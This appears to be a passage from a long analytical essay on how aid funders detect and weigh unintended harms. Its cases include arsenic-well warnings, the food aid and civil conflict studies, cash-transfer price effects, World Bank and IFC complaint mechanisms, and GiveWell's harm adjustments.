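Researchers could estimate how many of these people the arsenic killed because arsenic levels can differ sharply between neighbouring wells, and families had dug theirs without knowing which kind they would get. From 2000 one team followed nearly 12,000 adults in Araihazar, a district near Dhaka, and tested their wells. People whose water contained more than 150 micrograms of arsenic per litre were about 70 per cent more likely to die during the study than people whose water contained less than 10. A 2012 estimate, extrapolated from death rates in places like Araihazar, put the toll for the whole country at roughly 43,000 adult deaths a year.

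The response may have caused harm too. In the early 2000s, testers painted the spouts of contaminated wells red and urged families to stop drinking from them. Some families switched to distant wells, then carried and stored the water, while others went back to ponds. The economists Erica Field, Rachel Glennerster and Reshmaan Hussam compared families in the same village with and without arsenic beneath their land. Child death rates in the two groups were similar before the campaign. Afterwards, the rate was higher on contaminated land, by 27 per cent in an early version of the paper.

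Arsenic can harm infants, but if it explained the gap, the gap should have existed before the campaign. The switch to dirtier water is therefore the more likely cause. This estimate is weaker than the evidence that arsenic kills adults, because it comes from a working paper and because families who learned that their well was poisonous may have changed other things as well. If the estimate is right, the original wells had been protecting children, which an evaluator interested only in the poisoning would have missed.

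In 1992 the British Geological Survey tested water from 150 Bangladeshi wells for several toxic elements, but not for arsenic. Binod Sutradhar, a villager who had arsenic poisoning, sued the Survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council, arguing that the report on the tests had led the authorities to believe the water was safe. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed the claim without a trial. The judges held that the geologists owed him no duty of care because they had no control over the water supply and no responsibility for making it safe.

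So no court decided whether competent geologists should have tested for arsenic in 1992. A funder can't expect lawsuits to expose such gaps in testing, and villagers may do better going to the funder's complaint office, if it has one. The funder has its best chance to prevent the harm earlier, when somebody decides which substances to test for.

### American harvests and foreign wars

Aid workers at Goma feared that their food was sustaining an army, whose victims might live in another country. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, collected similar accounts from other wars. In the late 1960s the leader of Biafra, a region trying to break away from Nigeria, allowed aid in only on his own planes, charged the agencies for the flights and filled the spare space with weapons. In Somalia in the early 1990s, thieves and armed groups took between 20 and 80 per cent of food shipments.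 A funder cannot tell from such accounts whether food aid usually prolongs wars or did so only in the cases that people wrote about.

Nunn and Qian used the American wheat harvest to study whether food aid causes conflict, because comparing countries that get a lot of aid with countries that get little would be misleading. Donors send food to some countries because they are at war, which makes aid look harmful. They also hold food back when convoys cannot get through, which makes aid look harmless. The American harvest affected how much food a country received but had nothing to do with that country's politics. The US government bought wheat at a set price to support farmers, and after a good harvest it shipped some of the surplus abroad as aid the following year. Good weather in Kansas could therefore mean more free wheat in Haiti, regardless of events there.

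Every country faced the same American harvest, so Nunn and Qian also used the share of years in which each country received American food aid. Between 1971 and 2006, Haiti and Bangladesh received some every year, and Argentina never did. If food aid fuels wars, conflict should rise after good harvests in countries like Haiti and change much less in countries like Argentina. In simplified form, the paper estimates two equations:

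F = α(P × D) + controls

C = βF + controls

P is last year's American wheat harvest, D is the share of years in which the country received food aid, and F is the wheat it received this year. C indicates whether the country had a civil conflict, meaning fighting between the government and an opposition group that killed at least 25 people in battle that year. Economists call P × D an instrument. The second equation uses only the part of F that the first one predicts, so aid that donors sent because of a war does not distort the result. The controls cover each country's fixed characteristics, its weather, and anything that affected its whole region in a given year.

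Across 125 countries, each extra million tonnes of American wheat brought about 3,600 more tonnes of food aid to a country that always received it than to a country that never did. The risk of civil conflict also rose by about 0.9 percentage points more in the country that always received aid. Dividing the second figure by the first gives Nunn and Qian's estimate of β, which is 0.25 percentage points of conflict risk per 1,000 tonnes of aid. That much wheat was worth 275,000 dollars in 2008. The aid seemed to make conflicts last longer but had little effect on whether they started. The effect was clearest for conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year.

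This is a very large effect. The average country in the sample received 27,610 tonnes of American wheat a year and had a civil conflict in 17.6 per cent of years. If every tonne did as much damage as the estimate implies, the wheat would account for 7 of those 17.6 points, or two fifths of all civil conflict in these countries. Nunn and Qian don't claim this, and an estimate based on somewhat larger shipments after good harvests may not apply to the whole programme. Still, the size of the effect is a good reason to test the result rigorously.

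The design works only if American harvests affect foreign wars through food aid alone. A good harvest might also lower world wheat prices, which could calm or inflame a conflict. Nunn and Qian found almost no correlation between American harvests and wheat prices from 1975 to 2006. Including 1973 and 1974, the years of the first oil shock, makes the correlation moderately negative, but their controls for regional changes should remove most price effects.

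### The cassette-tape objection

Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, object that the 36 harvests may not be separate experiments. American wheat production rose during the 1970s, stayed high for years and then declined, and conflict in developing countries followed a similar path. Each year's figures closely resembled the previous year's, so the data may amount to only one event, a period of large harvests that happened to overlap with a period of many wars.

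To illustrate this, they ran a simpler version of the analysis that did not distinguish between regular and occasional recipients. They replaced the wheat harvest with worldwide sales of music cassettes, which also rose and then fell. The estimate of harm based on cassette sales was two thirds larger than the one based on harvests, and more precise.

Nunn and Qian's full design guards against such coincidences by comparing regular and occasional recipients in the same year, so a worldwide rise in wars should cancel out. But this works only if wars would have followed the same trend in both groups without the aid. Christian and Barrett show that conflict rose and fell strongly among the most regular recipients but not among the least regular. Something else that affected mainly the regular recipients could explain the whole result.

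They tested this by replacing the harvests with 1,000 invented series of numbers that drifted at random from year to year. Because the series were unrelated to aid or conflict, about half should have suggested that aid reduces conflict. Only 24 per cent did, even with the comparison between regular and occasional recipients. Christian and Barrett then repeated the exercise using changes from one year to the next, which removes slow trends, and the bias disappeared. When they did the same with the real harvests, in the simpler version of the analysis, their estimate was about as large as Nunn and Qian's but in the opposite direction, with food aid reducing conflict, and it was not statistically significant.

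Their argument does not show that food aid is harmless. If stolen food strengthens a rebel army gradually, an analysis of yearly changes could easily miss it, though anyone who believes this needs to explain the delay. The simulations also partly support Nunn and Qian. Only about 3.5 per cent of the invented series predicted food aid strongly enough to pass the usual test, which the real harvests passed. So the link between harvests and aid is probably real, and the doubt is about the link between aid and war.

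The dispute continues, but it has narrowed. The first version of the critique, Christian and Barrett's *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict* (2017), described the problem as "invalidating the claim that aid causes conflict". The version published in a leading journal, Christian and Barrett (2024), presents the problem as a general warning that this kind of analysis can produce mistaken results.

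Other economists reproduced Nunn and Qian's figures and found them robust to letting the effect of aid vary more freely, but this check did not address the shared trends. FORRT's *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this supportive check, so a funder who relied on the atlas would miss the most serious challenge. Sébastien Mary, an economist whose own analysis found that food aid reduces conflict, told the University of Kansas in 2019 that he had seen no clear explanation of why the harmful effects should outweigh the good ones.

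### Acting on a contested claim

When a claim of harm depends on one disputed method, the most useful evidence comes from a method with different weaknesses. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied a World Bank-funded village development programme in the Philippines that was open only to the poorest quarter of municipalities in each province. Municipalities just above and below the cut-off were nearly identical, so the cut-off created a natural experiment. Those that narrowly qualified suffered more deaths and injuries from conflict, mostly while officials were preparing the programme, perhaps because insurgents wanted to sabotage it. Shared worldwide trends can't explain a difference between municipalities on either side of the cut-off in the same year.

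Reed Wood and Christopher Sullivan compared the locations of humanitarian aid and attacks on civilians. According to AidData's *Aid to refugee camps brings help — and harm*, insurgent attacks increased when aid arrived in a conflict zone, while government attacks did not. This is weaker evidence, because agencies may send aid to places where violence is already getting worse.

Good studies of the question are rare. In a review that preceded his *The impact of development aid on organised violence* (2020), the political scientist Christoph Zürcher found 9,413 relevant studies. Only 19 had a plausible way of establishing cause, and most of those covered a single country. He concluded in that earlier review that aid in conflict zones was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, particularly in areas that were not already fairly secure.

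These studies don't confirm the figure of 0.25 points, because they cover other kinds of aid, but they do make the general mechanism believable. USAID also accepted, in a technical brief on Nunn and Qian's paper, that rebels could eat stolen food or exchange it for military supplies. A funder can act on a plausible but unproven harm, but the more expensive or harmful the precaution, the stronger the evidence should be. Registering families, counting sacks on arrival and recording thefts are cheap, and they help the hungry whether or not food aid affects conflict. Stopping food aid would be much harder to justify, because people would certainly go hungry, while the effect on the war is uncertain.

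A funder could also produce better evidence. When an agency doesn't have enough food for every district in the same month, it could draw lots to decide which districts receive it first, then compare attacks in the districts served earlier and later. This would miss effects on the war as a whole, but it would show whether convoys attract violence.

### The estimate of one project in four

*Aid and forgetting the enemy* (Davidson, Young and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 121 documents on aid in fragile and conflict-affected places, reports that "as many as one-quarter" of aid projects in conflict-affected countries "may have" negative unintended consequences. Some writers say that up to a quarter do have harmful side effects, but the review gives only a possible upper figure, which a funder should not quote as a measured rate.

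A rate drawn from documents also depends on how researchers chose the documents and what the writers looked for. Searching for reports about side effects raises the rate because it finds projects that had them. The rate is lower when evaluators never asked about side effects, and most in the Dutch and American reviews did not. The figure also cannot be compared with the 3.4 per cent from the crime studies, which had comparison groups and counted only one kind of outcome.

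The most common side effects the review found were that aid made the conflict worse, or unintentionally helped the opposing side's military regime or another armed group. Nearly all the assessments considered only the donor's point of view. Suppose an agency builds clinics in towns held by a government it supports. Patients there will probably praise the clinics. Families across the front line might report that the government had used the money it saved on health care to shell them, but evaluators seldom ask them. If interviewing them is too dangerous, the evaluation should state that one side's experience is missing.

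Adelaide University's *Defining unknown unintended consequences* (2026) reports that Angus Davidson has since developed a way to classify unintended consequences by whether anyone could have known about them in advance. A geologist could have found arsenic in 1992 by adding one test, so a funder can remedy that kind of failure with a better evaluation brief. To catch harms that nobody could have predicted, a funder needs to keep monitoring after the grant ends.

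### Cash and the price of eggs

Cash payments can harm neighbours who do not receive them. If half the families in a village have more money for food, sellers may raise their prices, and the other half must pay more with the same income. Two large experiments, in the Philippines and Kenya, produced very different results on whether this happens.

The Philippine programme pays poor families regularly if their children attend school and have health checks. A trial divided 130 villages at random into two equal groups, one of which received the programme early. Deon Filmer, Jed Friedman and colleagues compared the families in each group that did not qualify for payments. About two and a half years after the payments began, eggs and fresh fish cost more in the programme villages, while other foods did not. Young children in families that received cash grew better. Among children in families that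 received no cash, the share who were stunted, meaning unusually short for their age, rose by more than ten percentage points.

Green describes these children as going to bed hungry more often, but their height is stronger evidence of harm. It is consistent with them eating less protein because eggs and fish had become expensive. The harm was greatest where most families received payments.

In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly made one-off payments of about 1,000 dollars to more than 10,000 poor families. Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues randomly chose which of 653 villages received them. They also varied the share of villages that received them, from one third in some areas to two thirds in others. Average prices rose by about 0.1 per cent. Families who received nothing increased their spending by about as much as families who were paid, because recipients spent their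 money locally and nearby businesses and workers earned more.

The amount of money does not explain the difference. In the Philippine villages where payments were most widespread, they added roughly 15 per cent to local income, and in Kenya they were also worth about 15 per cent of the local economy at their peak. Other differences probably matter more:

- **What people bought.** Eggs and fresh fish spoil quickly, so traders cannot easily bring in more from far away. Grain and roofing sheets travel well, and many Kenyan families spent part of their money on better houses.
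- **Spare capacity.** Many Kenyan shops and mills had few customers for much of the day, so they could serve more people without raising prices. A fishing village cannot quickly catch more fish.
- **Remoteness.** In an experiment in rural Mexico that compared cash with free food, effects on prices were larger in isolated villages, where fewer traders compete.
- **What the researchers measured.** An average price rise of 0.1 per cent could hide a larger rise in one food that young children need.

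No experiment has varied all of these factors separately, so this explanation is an informed guess. If it is right, funders should worry most about regular payments to most families in an isolated place where fresh food is scarce. Paying every family there would cost only a little more, and no one would face higher prices without extra income.

### Whom to compare and how far away to look

An evaluator could easily have missed the harm in the Philippines by comparing families who received cash with neighbours who did not. In the invented figures below, 40 per cent of the children in every group would have been stunted without the programme.

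| Children | Stunted |
|---|---|
| In families with cash, in programme villages | 35% |
| In families without cash, in programme villages | 50% |
| In villages without the programme | 40% |

Compared with their neighbours, children in families that received cash seem to have gained 15 percentage points, but only 5 of those points are a real improvement. The other 10 are harm to the neighbours, which the comparison counts as a benefit. If six families in ten received cash, 41 per cent of all children in programme villages would be stunted, slightly more than with no programme.

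Comparing separate villages solves this problem but introduces another, because the villages may share a market. If cash pushes up the price of eggs in a town where both groups of villages shop, families in both will pay more, and the evaluator will find no difference in prices. Villages far enough away to escape the effect may differ in soil, roads or wages. Evaluators can vary the share of villages that receive the programme from area to area, as the Kenyan team did, and check whether prices rise where more people are paid.

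How far from a programme to look for harm depends on how the harm spreads. A new well affects the people who drink from it, and cash affects everyone who uses the same market. Stolen food can affect a whole country and its neighbours. A funder planning a cash grant could ask traders where people buy eggs, then record prices there each month, starting before the first payment. It should also pay to measure children in families that will receive no cash, both in programme villages and in villages beyond that market's reach.

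## Letting affected people report harm

Evaluators record a side effect, such as a change in the price of eggs, only if somebody thought to measure it. People who live beside a project often notice harm that evaluators did not look for. A complaint mechanism is an office through which these residents can demand an investigation. The best-known example is the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which grew out of a dispute over dams on India's Narmada river.

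### The Narmada dispute

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India 450 million dollars for Sardar Sarovar, the largest of these dams, and its canals. The reservoir would flood the homes of at least 100,000 people. The Bank already had resettlement rules, but villagers had no way to enforce them. The villagers marched, fasted and refused to leave, and campaigners abroad took their case to the governments that financed the Bank.

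In 1991 the Bank asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review. His team concluded in 1992 that neither the Bank nor India had properly assessed how the dam would affect people or the environment, and advised the Bank to step back. The Bank's board voted to continue if India met certain conditions. In March 1993 India gave up the rest of the loan instead of meeting them, and later finished the dam without the Bank.

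Getting one review had taken years of protest. American legislators threatened to withhold money from the Bank, and in September 1993 its board created the Inspection Panel. In 1999 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for investing in private companies, gained a similar office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO).

### From complaint to action plan

Two or more people who think a World Bank project has harmed them, or soon will, can write to the Panel themselves or through a representative. They don't have to say which rule the Bank broke, but they must have raised the problem with Bank staff first. The Panel accepts complaints from before the board approves a project until 15 months after the project closes. *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration*, by the Bank Information Center, a campaign group that monitors development banks, notes that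 the ombudsman's time limits are stricter.

The Panel's three members check whether a complaint is eligible, read the managers' reply, usually visit the area and advise the board whether to investigate. If the board agrees, the complainants and the borrowing government can try mediation first. Otherwise the Panel interviews residents, reads the Bank's files and decides whether the Bank broke its own rules, such as its safeguard policies, and whether that harmed anyone. It doesn't judge the government or the contractor, and it can't order anyone to pay.

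Managers then write an action plan for the board to approve. Since April 2016 they have reported on these plans twice a year, according to the Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). This means they assess their own work. In the year to June 2025 the Panel recommended independent verification of a plan for the first time, in a case from Togo, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

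The ombudsman works in much the same way, with some useful differences. A single person can complain, the complainants and the company can choose mediation at the start, and CAO itself checks whether the IFC carries out its plans. CAO's head can also open a case without a complaint.

Both offices handle few cases. The Inspection Panel processed eight new complaints in the year to June 2025 and registered six. In its first 25 years it received 128 complaints and began 36 investigations, according to the Devex opinion article *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. CAO (2025) handled 63 cases in 26 countries in the year to June 2025 and closed 18, five of them through agreements between the two sides. The IFC had adopted 88 per cent of CAO's recommendations in its action plans but had carried out only 17 per cent of the actions for particular projects. Some of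 those plans were recent, so the 17 per cent may rise. Even so, a funder that published only the adoption rate would look far more responsive than it was.

### A road in Uganda

The Bank was paying for a 66-kilometre road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal in western Uganda, which a Chinese company was building. Residents of Bigodi, a village on the route, complained to the Panel in December 2014 and again in September 2015, with help from a Ugandan charity, Joy for Children. They reported that road workers were having sex with schoolgirls, some of whom had become pregnant and left school. Women who worked on the road also reported harassment.

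Progress reports on a new road record kilometres built and money spent, but not pregnancies among schoolgirls. The Panel found in 2016 that the Bank had failed to plan for the arrival of a large male workforce in poor villages and had supervised the work too weakly to catch the abuse early.

The Bank had already cancelled its funding in December 2015. Cancellation penalised the government and the contractor but did not in itself help the girls. It also ended the Bank's financial leverage over the contractor and left residents beside an unfinished road, which the government later completed. The Bank paid separately for a programme of counselling, health care and schooling for abused children. It also tightened its rules, and since 2021 it has been able to bar contractors from Bank-financed work for two years if they fail to prevent or deal with sexual abuse.

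### The Bridge schools

Bridge International Academies ran low-cost private schools for poor families in Kenya. The IFC first invested in 2013, when Bridge had 211 schools and about 57,000 pupils, and put in 13.5 million dollars over two rounds. In 2018 a Kenyan human rights group complained to CAO, the IFC's ombudsman, on behalf of parents and teachers. CAO staff went to Kenya in February 2020 to look into that complaint, and residents in Nairobi told them that two teachers had sexually abused 15 children. CAO opened a separate case on its own initiative that September.

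Its investigators finished in October 2023. According to CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026), they found that the IFC had not considered the risk of sexual abuse before it invested, and that it had known of 23 incidents over the life of the investment. All but one had happened while the IFC was supposed to be supervising the company. The IFC gave up its direct stake in March 2022 without first working with the company on the problem, according to CAO's case page, *Kenya*. The IFC said it largely agreed with the findings.

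DFC, the American government's development lender, also funded Bridge. In March 2025 DFC's own complaint office concluded that the lender had known of the risk and failed to act, according to *Kenya* by Inclusive Development International, which supports the survivors. The group also alleges that IFC managers interfered with CAO's investigation. The IFC commissioned an independent review of its handling of the case but has refused to release the full findings, according to Accountability Counsel's *IFC pledges progress in Bridge case, but transparency debates endure* (2025).

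The longest dispute has been about money. CAO recommended that the IFC and Bridge set up a claims process offering survivors counselling, health care, legal help and, where appropriate, financial compensation. The IFC offered instead to pay for services open to any survivor of child sexual abuse in the counties where Bridge had operated. It would assess each case and give survivors money only to help them reach those services. The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, had wanted financial remedy, and the Democratic congresswoman Maxine Waters urged the US government to reject the plan, according to Devex's *World Bank's Banga apologizes to kids sexually abused at Bridge schools*. The board approved the plan in March 2024. A few months later, after a different CAO investigation of Bridge, the IFC again declined to arrange compensation, according to two people who spoke to The Intercept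 (2024).

The IFC's approach has merit because a child abused at home needs the same care as one abused at a Bridge school, and nobody has to prove where the abuse happened. Accountability Counsel's *IFC Response to Child Sexual Abuse Investigation Fails Survivors; Evades Responsibility* accepts that such services are worth funding but calls them "no substitute" for redress. That objection is persuasive because a funder that adopts the standard of consent or compensation owes something to the particular people it harmed, and a service open to everyone gives them nothing extra.

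The IFC had chosen two UN agencies, UNFPA and UNICEF, to run the planned three-year, $12 million programme and expected it to start in May 2026, but it had not begun by late July. Meanwhile, four former pupils who had complained to CAO were receiving interim help. At first, a telephone line gave them a different counsellor each time they called. Some had to write business plans with little guidance, then waited more than three months for a reply. Three of them attended a one-day course in managing money and received grants of about $309. The fourth, who had given up her education to support her family, missed the course and the grant because her job gave her no days off.

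CAO welcomed the IFC's decision to provide this support and noted that the survivors had since been offered help with further education, but it rated the support "Not Effective". CAO now rates separately whether the IFC did what it promised and whether the action worked. Its earlier single scale could hide cases in which the IFC had carried out the whole plan but people were still suffering from the harm.

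### Jam v. IFC

Budha Ismail Jam and other residents of Gujarat, in western India, lived near a coal-fired power station at Mundra, which the Tata group built with a 450-million-dollar loan from the IFC. They blamed the plant for damage to fishing grounds, groundwater and air. The ombudsman criticised the IFC's supervision in 2013, but the IFC's managers disputed much of the report. In 2015 the residents sued the IFC in Washington.

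The case depended on an American law of 1945 that gives international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity at the time, but since 1976 American courts have been able to hear some claims about their commercial activities. The IFC argued that it still had the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. In February 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against it by seven votes to one, holding that an international organisation's immunity changes along with that of foreign governments.

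The residents still lost. Their claim had to rest on commercial activity with a close enough connection to the United States, and in 2020 a federal judge decided that the claim rested mainly on events at the plant in India. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. No court decided whether the IFC was responsible for the damage.

Farmers in Honduras got further with a 2017 lawsuit against the IFC over its loan to Dinant, a palm oil company that they linked to killings and land seizures. In 2024 the IFC agreed to a multi-million-dollar settlement, which will pay for community projects that the farmers choose, such as health care or housing. EarthRights, which represented the farmers, says in *Honduran farmers hold the International Finance Corporation accountable* that this is the first time an international finance institution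 has agreed to a remedy to end such a lawsuit. The Supreme Court's ruling presumably strengthened the farmers' position, but the settlement set no legal precedent for other victims.

### The IFC's policy on remedy

Until April 2025, the IFC had no general policy on when it should help repair harm. That month, the boards of the IFC and of MIGA, the World Bank Group's insurer of foreign investments, approved an interim policy with a three-year trial period, published as IFC/MIGA (2025). According to a commentary in Common Dreams, the IFC will press client companies to make amends and will support "enabling activities" such as fact-finding, technical assistance and community development. The policy concentrates on these partly to limit the risks that the IFC sees in funding remedies directly.

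Pressure on a company works best while the company still needs the IFC's money. The IFC had already left Bridge when CAO finished its investigation, so a policy that relies on influence would have done little for the survivors. Accountability Counsel's *Statement by Civil Society and Community Organizations* (2025) nevertheless welcomed the policy as the World Bank Group's first on how to deliver remedy.

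A dispute in Cambodia soon exposed another weakness. In 2022 two local groups complained on behalf of 18 people who had borrowed from microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor families. The IFC had invested more than 400 million dollars in such lenders. According to The World's *World Bank rejects its own watchdog’s findings* (2026), CAO found that the lenders had pressed borrowers to sell farmland, take children out of school or borrow more, and that the IFC had broken its own policies. One family that earned about 750 dollars a year had borrowed about 37,000 dollars from four lenders.

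In June 2026 the IFC's board rejected the finding that the IFC had broken its policies. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) reports that the board approved only a plan to help the complainants use existing complaint procedures in Cambodia. The IFC argued that its environmental and social policies did not cover the risks of lending and debt collection, according to taz's *Mikrokredite in Kambodscha*. CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned. The IFC's managers had disputed findings before, including over Mundra, but The World describes this as the first time the institution itself had rejected findings.

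A complaint office of this kind judges a funder by the funder's own rules. If those rules don't cover debt collection, a family can lose its farm over a debt and the funder doesn't have to remedy it. The IFC is now revising its sustainability rules, so it could add debt collection to them.

In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to combine the Panel, its mediation service and CAO into one Independent Accountability Mechanism. The boards have since appointed Um Woo-chong, a former senior manager at the Asian Development Bank, to lead it from January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026). He will answer to the boards and not to the managers he investigates, but this won't protect him if a board rejects his findings. Campaigners doubted the new office's independence when the boards approved it, and its detailed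 policy had not yet been written, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026).

### Who gets to complain

Complaints revealed harm in Uganda, Kenya and Cambodia that counting kilometres of road, pupils or loans would not have shown. But victims can use a funder's complaint office only if they know who funded the project, and villagers who see a road builder's lorries may not know that the Bank lent the money.

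They also need help to complain. An outside group helped bring the first complaint in all three countries, and people in places without such a group probably file fewer complaints even when the harm is the same. The IFC knew of 23 incidents at Bridge, but only four former pupils filed complaints about abuse with CAO. Eighteen borrowers complained in Cambodia, where millions have microfinance debts. A funder therefore can't use the number of complaints to estimate how often its projects do harm, and a rise in complaints may only mean that more people have heard of the office.

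Reporting harm can be dangerous. More than 100 farmers have been killed since 2009 in the Honduran valley where Dinant operates. The Panel issued guidelines on protecting complainants from retaliation in 2016, but the IFC has refused to create an anonymous channel for anyone to report sexual abuse in its projects. It relies instead on the World Bank Group's ethics office, which doesn't investigate abuse at the companies the IFC finances. CAO reports that some people who worked on the Bridge investment did not feel comfortable reporting abuse to the company or IFC managers.

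The Bridge case suggests a partial solution. CAO heard about the abuse because its staff visited and talked to residents; no victim had written to it. Funders could send independent interviewers to some projects every year, whether or not anyone has complained, and let people speak to them privately. This would also reach people who cannot write a complaint or do not know they can.

### Private foundations

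The largest private foundations don't appear to have an office like the Panel or CAO. Many charities and foundations have hotlines for reporting fraud or misconduct, but these usually deal with one person's wrongdoing and don't give a harmed community the right to an independent investigation of the funder's own decisions.

Bridge's backers also included Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. Survivors could take their case to the complaint offices of the IFC and DFC, but these private backers offered no equivalent.

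The closest example among charities is probably WWF, a conservation organisation that raises money from the public and supports government-run parks. In 2019 journalists reported that guards in parks it supported had tortured and killed people. The following year an independent panel criticised how WWF had dealt with reports of such abuse, and WWF then appointed an ombudsperson to handle complaints from communities and arrange mediation.

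A small foundation could not justify employing permanent investigators, but several foundations could share one office and require grantees to display its telephone number, in local languages, wherever they work. The foundations would have to agree in advance to let the office publish its findings even if their trustees reject them. CAO published its report on Cambodia, so outsiders can at least compare its evidence with the board's reasons for dismissing it.

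## Setting harms against benefits across a portfolio

A complaint office finds harm to particular people, such as the borrowers in Cambodia. The funder still has to decide whether the programme that hurt them is worth continuing, and whether its grants as a whole do more good than harm. GiveWell is one of the few funders that publish calculations weighing harms against benefits. It is an American nonprofit that researches health and poverty charities and advises donors on where their money will do the most good.

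### How GiveWell counts harm

GiveWell measures good in units of value. One unit is the benefit of doubling a poor person's consumption for a year, and preventing the death of a child under five counts as 116 units. Staff estimate how many units a programme produces per dollar and compare that with a benchmark, which is roughly the good the same money would do if given to poor people as cash. In November 2025 the minimum for funding was 8 times this benchmark, according to GiveWell (2025). GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and also considers factors such as a charity's track record.

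Malaria Consortium, one of the charities GiveWell recommends, gives young children monthly courses of two antimalarial drugs, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine (SP) and amodiaquine, in the season when malaria spreads fastest. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) uses its December 2023 model to estimate that a million dollars protects about 176,000 children in Burkina Faso for a season. Without the drugs, 0.67 per cent of them would die within a year of malaria or of illnesses that malaria made worse. About 70 per cent of these deaths would fall in the malaria season, and the drugs prevent 79 per cent of those. The programme therefore prevents about 650 deaths at roughly 1,500 dollars each, which makes it 23 times as cost-effective as the benchmark.

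Staff then raise this figure to about 29 to account for fewer deaths among older people and higher earnings when the children grow up. Smaller benefits and drawbacks together add 19 per cent, which brings it to 34. Staff deduct 8 per cent for doubts about the charity's monitoring and use of money, then 43 per cent for the chance that another funder would have paid for the drugs anyway. The final figure is 18 times the benchmark.

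Harm to people enters only through the bundle, which contains ten percentages. GiveWell describes them as rough best guesses. Three of the ten look like harms:

| Possible harm | Adjustment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Children protected from malaria build up less immunity and fall ill later | −4% | Three trials found no such rebound in the following season; GiveWell has seen no long-term evidence |
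| The parasite becomes resistant to the drugs | −4% | Genetic markers of resistance to SP rose from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent among young children between 2016 and 2018 |
| Serious side effects | −1% | The drugs probably kill between 0 and 3 of every 100,000 children treated, and prevent 213 deaths |

Without these three deductions, the final figure would be a little over 19 instead of 18. GiveWell therefore deducts far more for the chance that its money makes no difference than for the chance that it hurts someone. That may be correct for this programme, since the side effects are rare and the benefits are large.

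The resistance figure, however, covers only resistance that already exists and makes the drugs work less well today. GiveWell thinks mass campaigns will probably cause more resistance, but leaves this out of the model. The added resistance would hurt some people who never took part, such as children born later and pregnant women, who take SP to prevent malaria. When it published the report, GiveWell had not reviewed the data for West Africa since 2020. A malaria specialist had told it in 2017 that resistance to the two drugs was unlikely to develop within five to ten years, a period that ends in 2027.

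### Discounting harms that are hard to measure

Sanjay Joshi, of the charity-research group SoGive, examined how GiveWell's staff arrive at such percentages in an entry to a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work. For drug resistance, staff started with a guess of −10 per cent. They scored the guess on how well evidence supported it, how easily they could model it, and how consistently GiveWell counted similar effects elsewhere. The scores were 1, 1 and 2, a total of 4. Each point is worth 10 per cent, so staff kept 40 per cent of the guess and entered −4 per cent.

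Discounting poorly evidenced effects towards zero is a sensible precaution for benefits, because a charity then gets little credit for something nobody can demonstrate. Joshi objects that for harms it favours the charity, since the less anyone knows about a harm, the less it counts. Joshi is right, because campaigns can increase resistance but can hardly reduce it. A reasonable starting guess for that harm is therefore above zero, and poor evidence is no reason to move the estimate towards zero.

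The discount makes little difference in Burkina Faso. If staff entered all three guesses in full, as −10, −10 and −1 per cent, the final figure would fall from 18 to about 16, still twice the minimum. The guesses themselves are a bigger worry. Of the 11 largest negative guesses on Joshi's list, nine were exactly −10 per cent, which suggests that staff were picking a round number. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) endorsed GiveWell's work overall but concluded that it could better justify its subjective inputs.

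A funder that picks the programmes with the highest estimates from a long list will tend to pick those whose estimates are too high, which statisticians call the optimiser's curse. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that staff mostly guard against this by adjusting key inputs sceptically. But shrinking an uncertain harm towards zero makes a programme look better, not worse.

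When a funder can't estimate a harm, it can ask how large the harm would have to be to change its decision. In Burkina Faso, future resistance would have to destroy more than half the programme's remaining value to bring it from 18 times cash to 8. In Mozambique, where resistance is more widespread, the margin is much smaller. In GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — Renewal Grant for SMC in Nampula Province, Mozambique* (2025), staff put the programme at about 9 times cash, so losing a ninth of its value would bring it to 8. They also listed their limited understanding of resistance in the region as a core reservation. GiveWell (2026) has since said it has been cautious about expanding in eastern and southern Africa, partly because certain drugs might increase resistance. So a harm missing from the model can still affect a decision, though outsiders can't see how much.

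### Reviews of past grants

GiveWell now reviews some grants two or three years later to compare its forecasts with what happened. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) presents the first two reviews. One grant, to a charity that pays parents in northern Nigeria to have their children vaccinated, prevented an estimated 7,900 deaths, against a forecast of 4,300. The other, for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria, will prevent about 450 deaths, against a forecast of 2,200.

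Neither review reported that a grant had directly hurt anyone. The closest case was the vitamin charity, Helen Keller Intl, which left two states soon after starting work there because new estimates suggested they were poor value. It had no plan for handing the work back to local governments, and GiveWell thinks this may have contributed to a later fall in the number of children getting supplements. That would count as harm only if fewer children ended up with supplements than if the charity had never come.

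GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discusses a grant for chlorine dispensers at wells and other water points. Staff had expected about half of people to use the dispensers, but only about a sixth did. The charity's monitoring had shown much higher use, and staff discovered the discrepancy because a separate study in Kenya happened to overlap with the programme. Monitoring that overstates benefits is probably also unreliable for detecting harm.

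These reviews compare costs, numbers reached and deaths prevented with the forecasts, so they are better at finding a shortfall than a harm nobody forecast. The exception is a review of mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which surveyors deliberately visited places where distribution had run into trouble. People there reported fraud and distributors who gave extra nets to people they knew.

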